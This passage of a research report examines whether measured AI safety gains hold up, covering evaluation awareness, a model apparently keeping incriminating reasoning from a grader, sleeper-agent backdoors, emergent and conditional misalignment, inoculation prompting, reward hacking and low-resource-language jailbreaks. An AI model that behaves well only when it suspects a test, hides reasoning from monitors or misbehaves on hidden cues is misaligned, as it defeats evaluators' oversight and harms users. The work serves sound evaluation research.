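| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 23% → 9% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% → 3% | 94% |

Both kinds of evidence point to a real improvement, and clinicians also found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. But in two of the three areas, the measured improvement was considerably larger in the selected conversations than in the traffic.

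The cause of the fall measured in real traffic is harder to identify. OpenAI had also started sending some sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and it had expanded access to crisis hotlines. It says it observed the 65% fall for self-harm while introducing both "additional safeguards and the improved model", so that figure can't be attributed to the new weights alone. The cases are also rare, with signs of psychosis or mania appearing in about 0.01% of messages, and OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change the results. The announcement gives no absolute failure rates or error margins for the falls measured in traffic.

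About two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported A/B test results, some of which contradicted the results on selected prompts. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored lower than its predecessor on hard conversations about emotional reliance (78.5% against 81.2%) but did better in live traffic, with high statistical confidence. GPT-5.1 Instant scored lower than its predecessor on hard mental health conversations (88.3% against 94.4%) but did slightly better in live traffic, though with low confidence.

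Both results could be right. The selected conversations are usually very long and contain bad replies from past models, so they are close to a worst case. A model could improve in typical conversations and get worse in extreme ones. A developer who reported only one of these figures would therefore mislead readers about the change.

### What the newest system cards report

Most comparisons in the system cards of late 2026 still come from tests rather than real use. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, OpenAI measures harmful content on hard prompts from past conversations and warns that the error rates don't represent average use. Its October documents, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also have sections headed "Evaluations with Challenging Prompts". Anthropic describes its comparisons between Claude Opus 5.5 and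 earlier models as pre-deployment evaluations. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, according to the company, calling a model safer than its predecessor means "it scored better on a set of evals someone built".

The Astra card includes one figure based on ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks by its own employees and had both GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol produce the final turn. A monitor flagged serious misconduct, such as deleting cloud data without permission, in 73 of Sol's attempts (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%). Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. In a test built to provoke cheating, Sol attacked a planted target in 55.4% of attempts and Astra in none. Both comparisons favour Astra, but only the replay of past tasks suggests how often misconduct might occur in everyday work, and it covers OpenAI's employees,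 not its customers.

The fall from 73 to 34 may partly reflect a change in the grader's errors. OpenAI judged misconduct from the models' written reasoning, and it also reports in the card that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. If the grader missed a larger share of Astra's misconduct than of Sol's, the true improvement would be smaller than 53%.

The simulation was also less convincing than the one for ChatGPT. A judge model mistook the simulated transcript for the real one 42.6% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than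 Sol. This check would miss cases where a model recognised the simulation but its reasoning didn't show it.

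## Does the model behave better because it recognises the test?

If a model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, an intervention can lower its harmful-output rate just by making it better at recognising tests. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", whether or not the model mentions it. The term doesn't imply human-like awareness.

### How recognition can look like an improvement

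Let *q* be the share of test prompts that the model recognises as a test. The measured rate is then

*q* × (rate when aware) + (1 − *q*) × (rate when unaware).

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of the prompts it recognises as tests and 10% of those it doesn't. If it recognises a fifth of the test prompts, its measured rate of harmful answers is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2%. If it recognises four-fifths of them after an intervention, the rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. The measured rate has fallen by about two-thirds, although the model's rates for recognised and unrecognised prompts haven't changed. With real users, the model might mistake 5% of prompts for tests both before and after the intervention, and its rate of harmful answers would stay at about 9.6%.

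The same effect can hide a real improvement. Suppose an intervention cuts the unaware rate from 10% to 5%, but also makes the model less likely to recognise the test, so that *q* falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The measured rate then rises from 2.8% to 4.2%.

Recognition alone can explain only a limited fall in the measured rate of harmful answers. If the model's behaviour when aware of the test and its behaviour when unaware both stay the same, the fall is largest when it never answers harmfully while aware. The measured rate is then proportional to 1 − *q*, where *q* is the share of prompts it recognises as tests. If *q* rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the new rate must be at least a quarter (0.2/0.8) of the old one, so a 95% fall must involve some other change. This assumes that the newly recognised prompts are typical. If they previously drew harmful answers more often than other prompts, recognition could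 explain more.

Some kinds of training seem to make a model more likely to recognise tests. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) compared three stages in the training of OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. Mentions of tests were about equally common in its reasoning after training on example answers and after training on preferences between answers, but substantially more common after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

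### Three ways to measure awareness

The formula requires *q*, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers estimate it by asking the model, reading its stated reasoning or reading its activations.

A model that identifies a test when asked, as GPT-5.2 did with transcripts of conventional tests, may not have recognised it while responding. It may also be reacting to the format. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, had 37 open-weight models sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. The best model had an AUROC of 0.714, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.819 for people. When tests and real requests each came in both exam-like and casual wording, the best score fell to 0.622. The score of one version of Gemma 2, which had mostly been detecting exam-like wording, fell from 0.676 to 0.508.

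Developers more often have a language model search the tested model's reasoning for statements such as "this may be a test". This misses cases where the tested model recognises the test but doesn't say so, and the result also depends on how much it writes. The forum post *measuring non verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval* examined models that researchers had trained to add type hints (Python annotations) when tested. By default, these models nearly always mentioned the test when they added extra type hints. When told to answer without reasoning, they could add the hints without mentioning a test.

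Results from the UK AI Security Institute show how badly these two measures can disagree. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, report the figures and trace them to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
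| Mentions being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

A developer who looked only at the second row would conclude that awareness had fallen by about four-fifths. Suppose both models had harmful-output rates of 1% when aware and 10% when unaware. If the second row were the true *q*, the measured rate would rise slightly, from 9.0% to 9.8%. If the first row were the true *q*, the measured rate would fall from 8.9% to 5.9%. Neither row is *q*, because one measures what the model can recognise when prompted and the other measures what it writes unprompted. The institute's own *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models sabotage safety research, separately analyses their ability to distinguish tests from deployment and their propensity to do so.

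A model that says less often that it is being tested is not necessarily hiding anything. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card, thezvi predicts that later versions will recognise tests better and mention them less. Some of that silence may be strategic, but it may also become so obvious to the model that it is being tested that it doesn't need to work this out in words.

A model's activations could in principle reveal that it recognises a test even when its replies don't say so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes from 16 pairs of statements, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In all six open-weight models they studied, the probe at the best layer distinguished honesty-test prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's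 replies to the honesty test expressed no awareness of being tested, and the probe scores hardly predicted which replies did. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, which was not much better than a random direction in the activations would give.

The probes could be detecting awareness that the models don't state. They could also be detecting ordinary differences between test questions and chat messages, which may have no effect on behaviour. The probe scores alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

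### Does awareness change behaviour?

Even a large rise in *q* matters only if the model behaves differently when it recognises the test. According to Donnelly and colleagues, *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (Aranguri and Bloom, 2026) reports that stated awareness often goes with safer behaviour across models. But an obviously harmful request is likely to make a model both suspect a test and refuse, so the two could occur together even if neither caused the other.

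To find out whether awareness has an effect, researchers have to change it while keeping the request the same. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, did this with three open-weight models of 32 billion parameters. They first trained a probe to distinguish passages of reasoning that suspected a test from passages that didn't. They then edited the weights most closely aligned with the probe's direction, which made the models either more or less likely to reason about being tested. Finally, they gave the models 150 harmful tasks, such as forging an academic transcript, and counted how often each model used the tool it needed to comply. These are the results for tasks that named real institutions:

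| Model | Unedited | Less aware | More aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

Two of the models complied with harmful requests more often when they were made more aware of being tested. An intervention that only made those models better at recognising tests would therefore raise their measured rates and look like a failure. Qwen3 came closer to the usual worry that models behave better when they recognise a test, since its compliance doubled when it was less aware. But its rate also rose slightly when it was more aware, so a simple difference between aware and unaware behaviour can't explain the whole pattern. Abdelnabi and Salem found no significant change on HarmBench or on requests they wrote themselves, perhaps because the grader for those tests was poor at judging partial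 compliance.

The correlation between test awareness and compliance would have been misleading here. On an earlier set of requests, unedited QwQ carried out 16.4% of tasks when its reasoning mentioned a possible test and 38.8% when it didn't. Abdelnabi and Salem think this gap arose because the second group of tasks was less harmful, not because awareness made the model safer.

The effect may depend on what the model thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes reasoning that the user is testing the model's ability to follow instructions from reasoning that the user is testing its boundaries. In Qwen3-32B, compliance rates were 24 to 46 percentage points higher with the first kind of reasoning than with the second. A model that mistakes a harmful request for a test of skill might well comply to pass it. A single measure of awareness combines the two kinds, so an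 intervention could change behaviour by changing their proportions while *q* stays constant.

Nayan and colleagues changed the prompt instead of the weights, giving 35 models 200 HarmBench requests with different statements about the situation. Average compliance was 18.0% without a statement, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Both statements lowered compliance, although they should have had opposite effects if only recognising a test mattered. Perhaps both made the request seem more serious. Telling the models that the situation was hypothetical had almost no effect on average, but it raised one small model's compliance by 30 points.

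Other experiments alter what the model writes about the test. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*, added or removed statements about being tested in open-weight reasoning models. According to Donnelly and colleagues, this had at most a small effect on the models' answers. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which similar changes did affect how often models took covert actions.

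A model's behaviour might also depend on something it never states. *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) links safer scores to knowledge of evaluations that models acquire in training. Donnelly and colleagues note that this may happen even when the reasoning never mentions a test. If so, Knecht and colleagues could be right that models' statements about being tested matter little, and test scores could still overstate how safe the models are.

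### Anthropic's experiments on its own models

Anthropic has tried to suppress Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested. It measured how the model's activations differed between prompts that described a test and prompts that described an ordinary conversation, then subtracted that difference as the model ran. As a control, it subtracted unrelated differences, such as the one between a train arriving and a train leaving.

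One of the four awareness directions made a clear difference in automated audits, where another model tries to draw out bad behaviour. Subtracting it made the model say less often that it was being tested. It also moderately increased misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from an operator. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose above that of unmodified Opus 4.5, but the comparison isn't fair because Opus 4.5 might also have behaved worse under the same treatment.

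In tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero even when the model said much less often that it was being tested. This would be reassuring if the model had stopped recognising the tests. Anthropic checked this with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. It applied the oracle to 50 random points in each blackmail transcript and counted the model as aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. By this measure, unstated awareness was very common without the intervention and still fairly common with it.

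The counting rule can overstate awareness. If the oracle wrongly reported awareness at 2% of points, and its errors were independent, it would flag 64% of transcripts from a model that was never aware of the test. The low rate of blackmail therefore doesn't show that the model behaves well when unaware, or that awareness caused its good behaviour.

Anthropic gives two explanations for the increase in misuse. Opus 4.6 may be more likely to help with misuse in real settings than its test scores suggest. Alternatively, the model may recognise misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test, in which case it would be just as cautious with real users. The formula treats the aware rate as one that never applies to real users. If the second explanation is right, that rate would apply whenever a dangerous request made the model suspicious.

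Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, is a more direct example of training that may have raised a test score by making the model more aware of being tested. Anthropic found that this awareness increased dramatically on alignment tests during the model's training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reports that when researchers suppressed features related to fake or suspicious content, which had become stronger during alignment training, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. At least part of its improvement over Claude Sonnet 4 therefore seems to have depended on those features, although a feature for suspicious content could also help a model refuse a real criminal.

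### Can awareness be separated from refusal?

Subtracting an awareness direction may affect more than awareness. If it overlaps with the direction that produces refusals, the model will refuse less often even if awareness doesn't affect refusal. Anthropic's control directions rule out effects of steering in general, but they can't rule out this overlap.

Feng and colleagues tested for it in QwQ-32B by changing the activity of individual neurons, the units whose outputs add up to each layer's result. They looked for neurons whose activity differed between sentences that mentioned a test and other sentences in the same reasoning, then held those neurons at the level usual in the other sentences. Across the models and tests they tried, between 12.6% and 51.8% of answers originally stated awareness of being tested. Holding 5,000 neurons reduced that share to at most 1.4%, while holding random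 neurons had little effect.

QwQ also refused fewer harmful requests. This could not be mainly because its reasoning mentioned tests less often, since refusals also fell on SORRY-Bench requests where the reasoning never mentioned a test with or without the treatment. QwQ refused 56.5% of those requests normally, 54.5% with 30,000 random neurons held and 46.4% with 30,000 awareness neurons held.

Feng and colleagues then repeated the treatment while preserving the part of each layer's output that pointed in the refusal direction. Stated awareness stayed low, but some of the refusals came back. By comparing the two treatments on 440 requests, with three runs each, they divided the fall in refusals into three parts:

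- The loss of statements about tests accounted for 4–10%, and the uncertainty ranges included zero.
- The neurons' direct contribution to refusal accounted for 48–57%.
- The remaining 39–47% came from weaker unstated awareness or from other changes inside the model, and the experiment can't separate these.

Awareness and refusal can therefore be partly separated, at least in this model. About half of the apparent effect of awareness came from suppressing neurons that also help produce refusals. Similar side effects could have exaggerated the results of earlier steering experiments. The finding that statements about tests have little influence agrees with Knecht and colleagues.

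Two studies of the same model, QwQ, disagree. When Abdelnabi and Salem made the model less aware that it was being tested, it carried out fewer harmful tasks, whereas Feng and colleagues found that it refused less often. The studies used different tasks and suppressed awareness in different ways, and either difference may explain the disagreement. There is not yet a reliable general estimate of how much awareness changes the rate of harmful outputs, or even in which direction.

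### A model that marks the tests it recognises

Methods for reading activations are hard to check because nobody knows when a normal model has recognised a test without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues tried to solve this with a model organism, a model trained to have a known property. Their model writes the symbol § in its answer when it recognises a test, but is trained not to mention the test in its reasoning.

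Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional company. According to the documents, the company's X100 models write § whenever they believe they are being evaluated. The trained model learned the habit but reasoned openly about tests and the symbol. The researchers therefore used a second model to edit those passages out of the reasoning, and trained the original model to prefer the edited versions. In most of their tests, they told the model in the system prompt that it was an X100.

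How often the symbol appeared depended strongly on what the model was told. On HarmBench requests, it appeared in 5.0% of answers by default and in 94.3% when the system prompt said that this was an evaluation. When the system prompt said that it was not an evaluation, the symbol appeared in fewer than 1% of answers on every set of prompts in the comparison. The share of answers that stated a suspicion about the purpose of HarmBench requests also fell, from 14.0% in the original model to 0.5%.

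Without such hints, the model wrote the symbol mostly when the prompt was formatted like an exam. The symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but in only 2.6% of answers to StrongREJECT and 14.8% of answers to real WildChat messages. It tended to appear on prompts that the original model had called test questions (a correlation of 0.42), but not on those where it had suspected the user of testing its behaviour (−0.09). That suspicion matters more for safety tests than recognising a test question does. The model also rarely wrote the symbol in tests where it acted as an agent, even when told that it was being evaluated.

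Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They used ten linear probes, activation oracles, and 22 versions of the Jacobian Lens, a method that translates activations into the words they make more likely. They built all of these on the original model, so none could simply learn what the symbol meant. The table gives the AUROC of the best version of each method just before the model starts to reason:

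| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

No method worked on all four sets. The last two sets were made for studying evaluation awareness, and on Triggers every method performed close to chance. The BBH scores are also less impressive than they look, because the first word of the prompt alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. These scores come from the best of many versions, so a tester who had to choose a version in advance would probably do worse. Probes built from contrasting statements about tests and real users, the type that Heidari and colleagues used, had medians between 0.45 and 0.56.

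Donnelly and colleagues consider the task fairly easy, since the model relies on conspicuous cues and openly signals its recognition, so methods that fail here are unlikely to detect subtler awareness. But the methods may also have failed because the training taught the model to attach § to exam-like prompts in a way that has little to do with how the original model represents being tested. The second stage of training could have encouraged this, because it used only benchmark answers with the symbol and WildChat answers without it. In that case, tools built on the original model would be measuring something different.

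The experiment shows that a low probe score is poor evidence that a model failed to recognise a test. It covers only one model and one training method, so it doesn't rule out detecting unstated awareness from activations. Anthropic's estimate of unstated awareness in the blackmail test also used an activation oracle, so it needs similar caution.

### What a before-and-after study should report

A developer should report awareness for both the old and new versions, using the same prompts and reasoning settings. It should report stated awareness separately from answers to a later question, since the two moved in opposite directions between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The developer can then calculate the largest fall in the harmful-output rate that greater recognition could explain. With the institute's figures of 12.5% and 45.5% as rough values of *q*, that limit is 1 − 0.545/0.875, or about 38%.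 If the rate had fallen by 90%, greater recognition would be unlikely to account for most of the fall.

It also helps to report the harmful-output rate separately for answers in which the model mentions being tested and answers in which it doesn't. If the rate falls in both groups after the intervention, this suggests that something besides test recognition has changed. It isn't proof, because each group may contain different prompts before and after the intervention.

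The developer can also run both versions with and without a statement that the conversation is not an evaluation. The wording matters, because in the model organism that statement almost eliminated the symbol, while a statement that the model was in deployment often changed little. Such statements can affect behaviour in other ways, as Nayan and colleagues found, so the developer should compare the old and new versions under the same statement. If the improvement is much smaller with the statement than without it, recognising the test may explain part of the improvement.

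The most useful addition is a test that neither version of the model is likely to recognise. Replayed conversations from real users are the best available source, because models class them as tests far less often than conventional safety prompts. Developers usually have to invent the situations used to test agents. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that agents' awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. Convincing company names and email addresses may therefore do little to disguise a test if no real employer would assign the task.

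Suppose the rate of harmful outputs falls after the intervention from 8.2% to 2.8% on a standard test, but only from 9.6% to 9.5% on less recognisable prompts of similar difficulty. The intervention has then done almost nothing for users. If the rate on those prompts instead falls from 9.6% to 3.3%, recognition of the test is no longer a good explanation, and the developer can then check whether the improvement holds in other settings.

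## Does the improvement survive a change of context?

A model may behave well only when it recognises a test. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) groups this with other cases in which a cue in the prompt decides how a model behaves. The cue can be an ordinary topic, layout or language, and users may supply it without knowing. To find out whether an improvement is general, a developer therefore has to repeat the test in other contexts, especially ones that resemble the data that taught the model to behave badly.

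### Sleeper agents

In an early study, *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and code with security holes when it gave the next. This behaviour survived the standard kinds of safety training, including adversarial training, which searches for prompts that draw out bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the exact cue, so that similar prompts no longer drew out the bad behaviour.

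Hubinger and colleagues had taught the behaviour by example. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) points out that the Hubinger experiment tests whether safety training removes such behaviour once it exists, but not whether ordinary training could produce it by accident. When researchers later tried to rebuild these models with open weights, whether safety training removed the behaviour depended on the model and on details of how they had planted it.

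### Emergent misalignment

Behaviour that depends on a cue can also develop without anyone deliberately training it. The best evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user that it was insecure. The model also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

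Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Further training on only 200 harmless examples appeared to cure the model trained on insecure code, which no longer gave misaligned answers to their test prompts.

But those prompts did not look like programming tasks, and the original experiment had already shown that this matters. GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the questions evoked a coding context. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, therefore tested three interventions with both ordinary questions and questions that resembled the bad training data:

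- mixing good examples into the bad data;
- training on good examples after the bad data;
- inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the bad behaviour is wanted or allowed.

Most of their tests used eight open questions, each asked 100 times. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how well they fitted human values, and answers scoring below 30 counted as misaligned. The researchers left out incoherent answers. In most tests they also left out answers containing substantial code (or recipes, in an experiment on cooking), so the rates don't simply count repetitions of the training data.

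### Adding good examples

In the cooking experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained something poisonous and every other dish was safe. They wrote each test question in two versions that differed only in whether they mentioned fish or the sea. These are three of the results for GPT-4o when 20% of the recipes were poisonous:

| Subject of the question | Ordinary version | Version about fish or the sea |
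|---|---|---|
| Making money quickly | 0% | 4.3% |
| Feeling bored on a trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| Choosing historical guests for a dinner party | 0% | 1.4% |

The model did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness, so that test would not have revealed the problem either. The separation between contexts was less complete in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

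In a second experiment, the team mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the eight questions once without a system prompt and once with one that made the model format its answer like code.

| Model | Ordinary questions, up to 90% insecure code | Coding prompt, 20% insecure code | Coding prompt, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
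| GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Adding one good conversation to the training data for every nine insecure programs was enough to make GPT-4o look almost perfectly aligned on ordinary questions. Under the coding prompt, cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered its rate of misaligned answers by less than 3 percentage points, and some misalignment remained even at 5%. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, showed a similar pattern with both insecure code and bad security advice.

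Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit bad training data in two ways, by becoming worse in general or by becoming worse only in contexts like those of the bad data. Training on good conversations about other subjects discourages the general change. When the bad data is code, these conversations do much less to discourage the change specific to code, because they seldom contain any.

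Training on good examples afterwards worked much better. The team first trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 good conversations. After all 10,000, the rate of misaligned answers was close to zero on ordinary questions and 0.41% with the coding prompt. The second rate is roughly ten times the first, but far below the 25.0% for the model trained on the 90% mixture. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports a similar effect of order for a behaviour its researchers wanted to keep. Mixing in harmless data from the start preserved the behaviour, while adding the same data later eroded it. That comparison used separate training runs, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

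A rate of 0.41% is easy to miss. A tester who asked each of the eight questions ten times with the coding prompt would have about a 28% chance of seeing a single misaligned answer. To raise that chance to 95%, the tester would need about 730 answers. Without the coding prompt, even 730 answers might well include no misaligned ones.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting keeps the bad training examples but changes the instructions that come with them. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) explains that if an instruction already accounts for the bad behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to become bad in general. The developer omits the instruction when people use the model. The risk is that the model learns to behave badly whenever it sees something like the instruction.

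Betley and colleagues had earlier trained models on the same insecure code, but with users who asked for it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching, and found no broad misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues tested such models again. GPT-4.1 still gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions came with a classroom setting, even though the classroom text said that the answer would not contain deliberate errors. GPT-4o reached only 0.3% under the same conditions, so the effect varies considerably between models.

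The most extreme result came from training models on 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The questions for those 90 answers all requested the same unusual format. When a tester requested that format and asked for the model's name, models trained without inoculation claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Seven of the ten models trained with inoculation did so at most 1% of the time. The researchers then excluded one model in which inoculation had failed and tested the other nine with the inoculation prompt restored. Those nine claimed to be Hitler almost every time, so inoculation had made the behaviour rarer by default but more reliable when that prompt was present.

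Other prompts also brought the persona back in some models, including one that told the model to do the opposite of the inoculation prompt. Inoculation doesn't fully explain these results, because a request for humour raised the rate from 31% to 69% even in models without inoculation. In some inoculated models, it raised the rate to as much as 90%. When the team used a different inoculation prompt, only prompts with nearly the same meaning restored the persona.

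Riché and colleagues also found that prompts with a similar structure, shared keywords or the opposite meaning could restore behaviour that inoculation had suppressed. This is useful support, although the two teams share a member. As an alternative to inoculation prompting, Riché's team trained a small set of extra weights to produce the bad behaviour, attached it while the model learned its task, and then discarded it. The simplest version left fewer and weaker cues than inoculation prompting did. But it also kept less of the behaviour the researchers wanted the model to learn, and a more elaborate version that kept more of it left more cues.

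### Does the cue cause the behaviour by itself?

A strange prompt might make any model give strange answers, or might confuse the grader. Dubiński and colleagues tested for this with several controls. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the coding prompt, so the prompt alone was not enough. For the classroom setting, they trained copies of GPT-4.1 to answer similar requests with secure code. These copies gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the setting, so fine-tuning on code plus the setting was not enough either. The misaligned answers required both the bad training data and a suitable cue.

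The cue also didn't have to be exact. Several other prompts that suggested programming raised the rate in GPT-4o, though saying that the user was a programmer had a more moderate effect than a code template. Users are therefore more likely to trigger the behaviour by accident than they would be with a secret password. For example, a programmer could do so by pasting a question into a code template.

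### Does more realistic training prevent it?

In these experiments, the models mostly learned from answers written by another model. Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, meaning that the model produces its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. Dubiński and colleagues approximated on-policy training by fine-tuning models on their own answers, and compared the results with those from training on another model's answers. Each rate below comes from a test that included the inoculation prompt or a setting similar to it.

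| Model and bad data | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, obvious lies about trivia | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, obvious lies about trivia | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, obvious lies about trivia | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | 8.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, bad security advice for teaching | 11.6% | 0% |

On-policy training can evidently prevent conditional misalignment, but it made almost no difference to Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data also had uneven results. It cut DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 18.4% to 3.1%, although training on the same answers without the reasoning had already brought it down to 6.3%. Qwen3-32B stayed at 17.0% with the reasoning included. A developer can't assume that a method that worked on one model will work on another.

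Some evidence comes from training that is closer to what companies do. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied models that learned to reward hack, which means getting the reward for a task without doing it, for instance by making a program exit before anyone can test it. These models became broadly misaligned. According to Dubiński and colleagues, safety training on chat-like prompts then reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. Nobody had planted a cue, so the distinction between chatting and acting probably came from the safety training, which covered only chat-like prompts.

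MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that inoculation prompting reduced misalignment by 75–90%. This is compatible with the results on conditional misalignment because their tests left out the inoculation prompt, and Dubiński and colleagues found large reductions without it too. On-policy training and written reasoning may also have helped, and reward hacking is a milder fault than adopting Hitler's persona.

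Replications of the finding have had mixed results. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on programming problems with faulty tests and found that the models that learned to cheat became more misaligned. With inoculation prompting, cheating models scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny mention another replication that found no measurable benefit. They tested for general misconduct, such as blackmail or framing a colleague, so their result does not show how inoculated models respond to cues that resemble the inoculation prompt.

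Researchers also tried to inoculate a model by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model endorsed this view when questioned, even when challenged. After it learned to cheat, however, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models trained without the documents. A model's answers about a behaviour in an interview may therefore be a poor guide to how it acts elsewhere.

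### How serious is conditional misalignment?

All three interventions greatly reduced misaligned answers to ordinary questions, and Dubiński and colleagues say they often reduced misaligned answers to questions with a cue as well. A model that misbehaves only in a few contexts is generally safer than one that misbehaves everywhere, as long as the developer knows about those contexts.

The experiments were also small and artificial. Few developers would knowingly train a model on poisonous recipes, and the team did not test its models under full reinforcement learning. Eight open questions are too few to estimate how often a released model would cause harm. But companies combine data from many sources and may include bad data without noticing. Good data from the other sources could then hide the effect from standard tests.

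The practical risk depends on how often users supply the cue, because the overall rate is a weighted average of the rates with and without it. For GPT-4o with a fifth of insecure code in the mix, those rates were 22.3% with the cue and 0.4% without. If 1% of requests contained the cue, the overall rate would be about 0.6%. In a programming service where 30% of requests contained it, the rate would be about 7%. Real requests are much less provocative than the eight test questions, so these overall rates are illustrations, not forecasts. Still, they show why a developer who uses a chat model in a coding product should not rely on the model's existing safety results.

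### Changing the language

Translating a request changes its wording but keeps its meaning. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, tested whether safety instructions have the same effect in different languages. He simulated groups of ten AI agents, varied how many of them had the instructions, and scored each group on an index of harmful group behaviour. As more agents were given the instructions, the score fell by about 1.8 standard deviations in English but rose by about 0.8 in Japanese. When he extended the experiment to 16 languages, the instructions had the expected benefit in eight, and no effect or a harmful one in the other eight.

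This is weaker evidence than the work on conditional misalignment. The study is a single-author preprint, its index describes groups of agents rather than single answers, and the intervention was a prompt instruction, with no further training. The English benefit appeared in all three model families that Fukui tested, but the Japanese reversal depended on the model. The result is still a good reason to distrust a safety claim that rests on English tests alone.

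Fukui also cites earlier work in which translating harmful requests into languages with little training data got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time. As the Scots Gaelic jailbreak showed, such answers may be useless, so the tester needs a grader that works in each language. The tester should also run the model in each language both before and after the intervention.

### Designing a test for hidden cues

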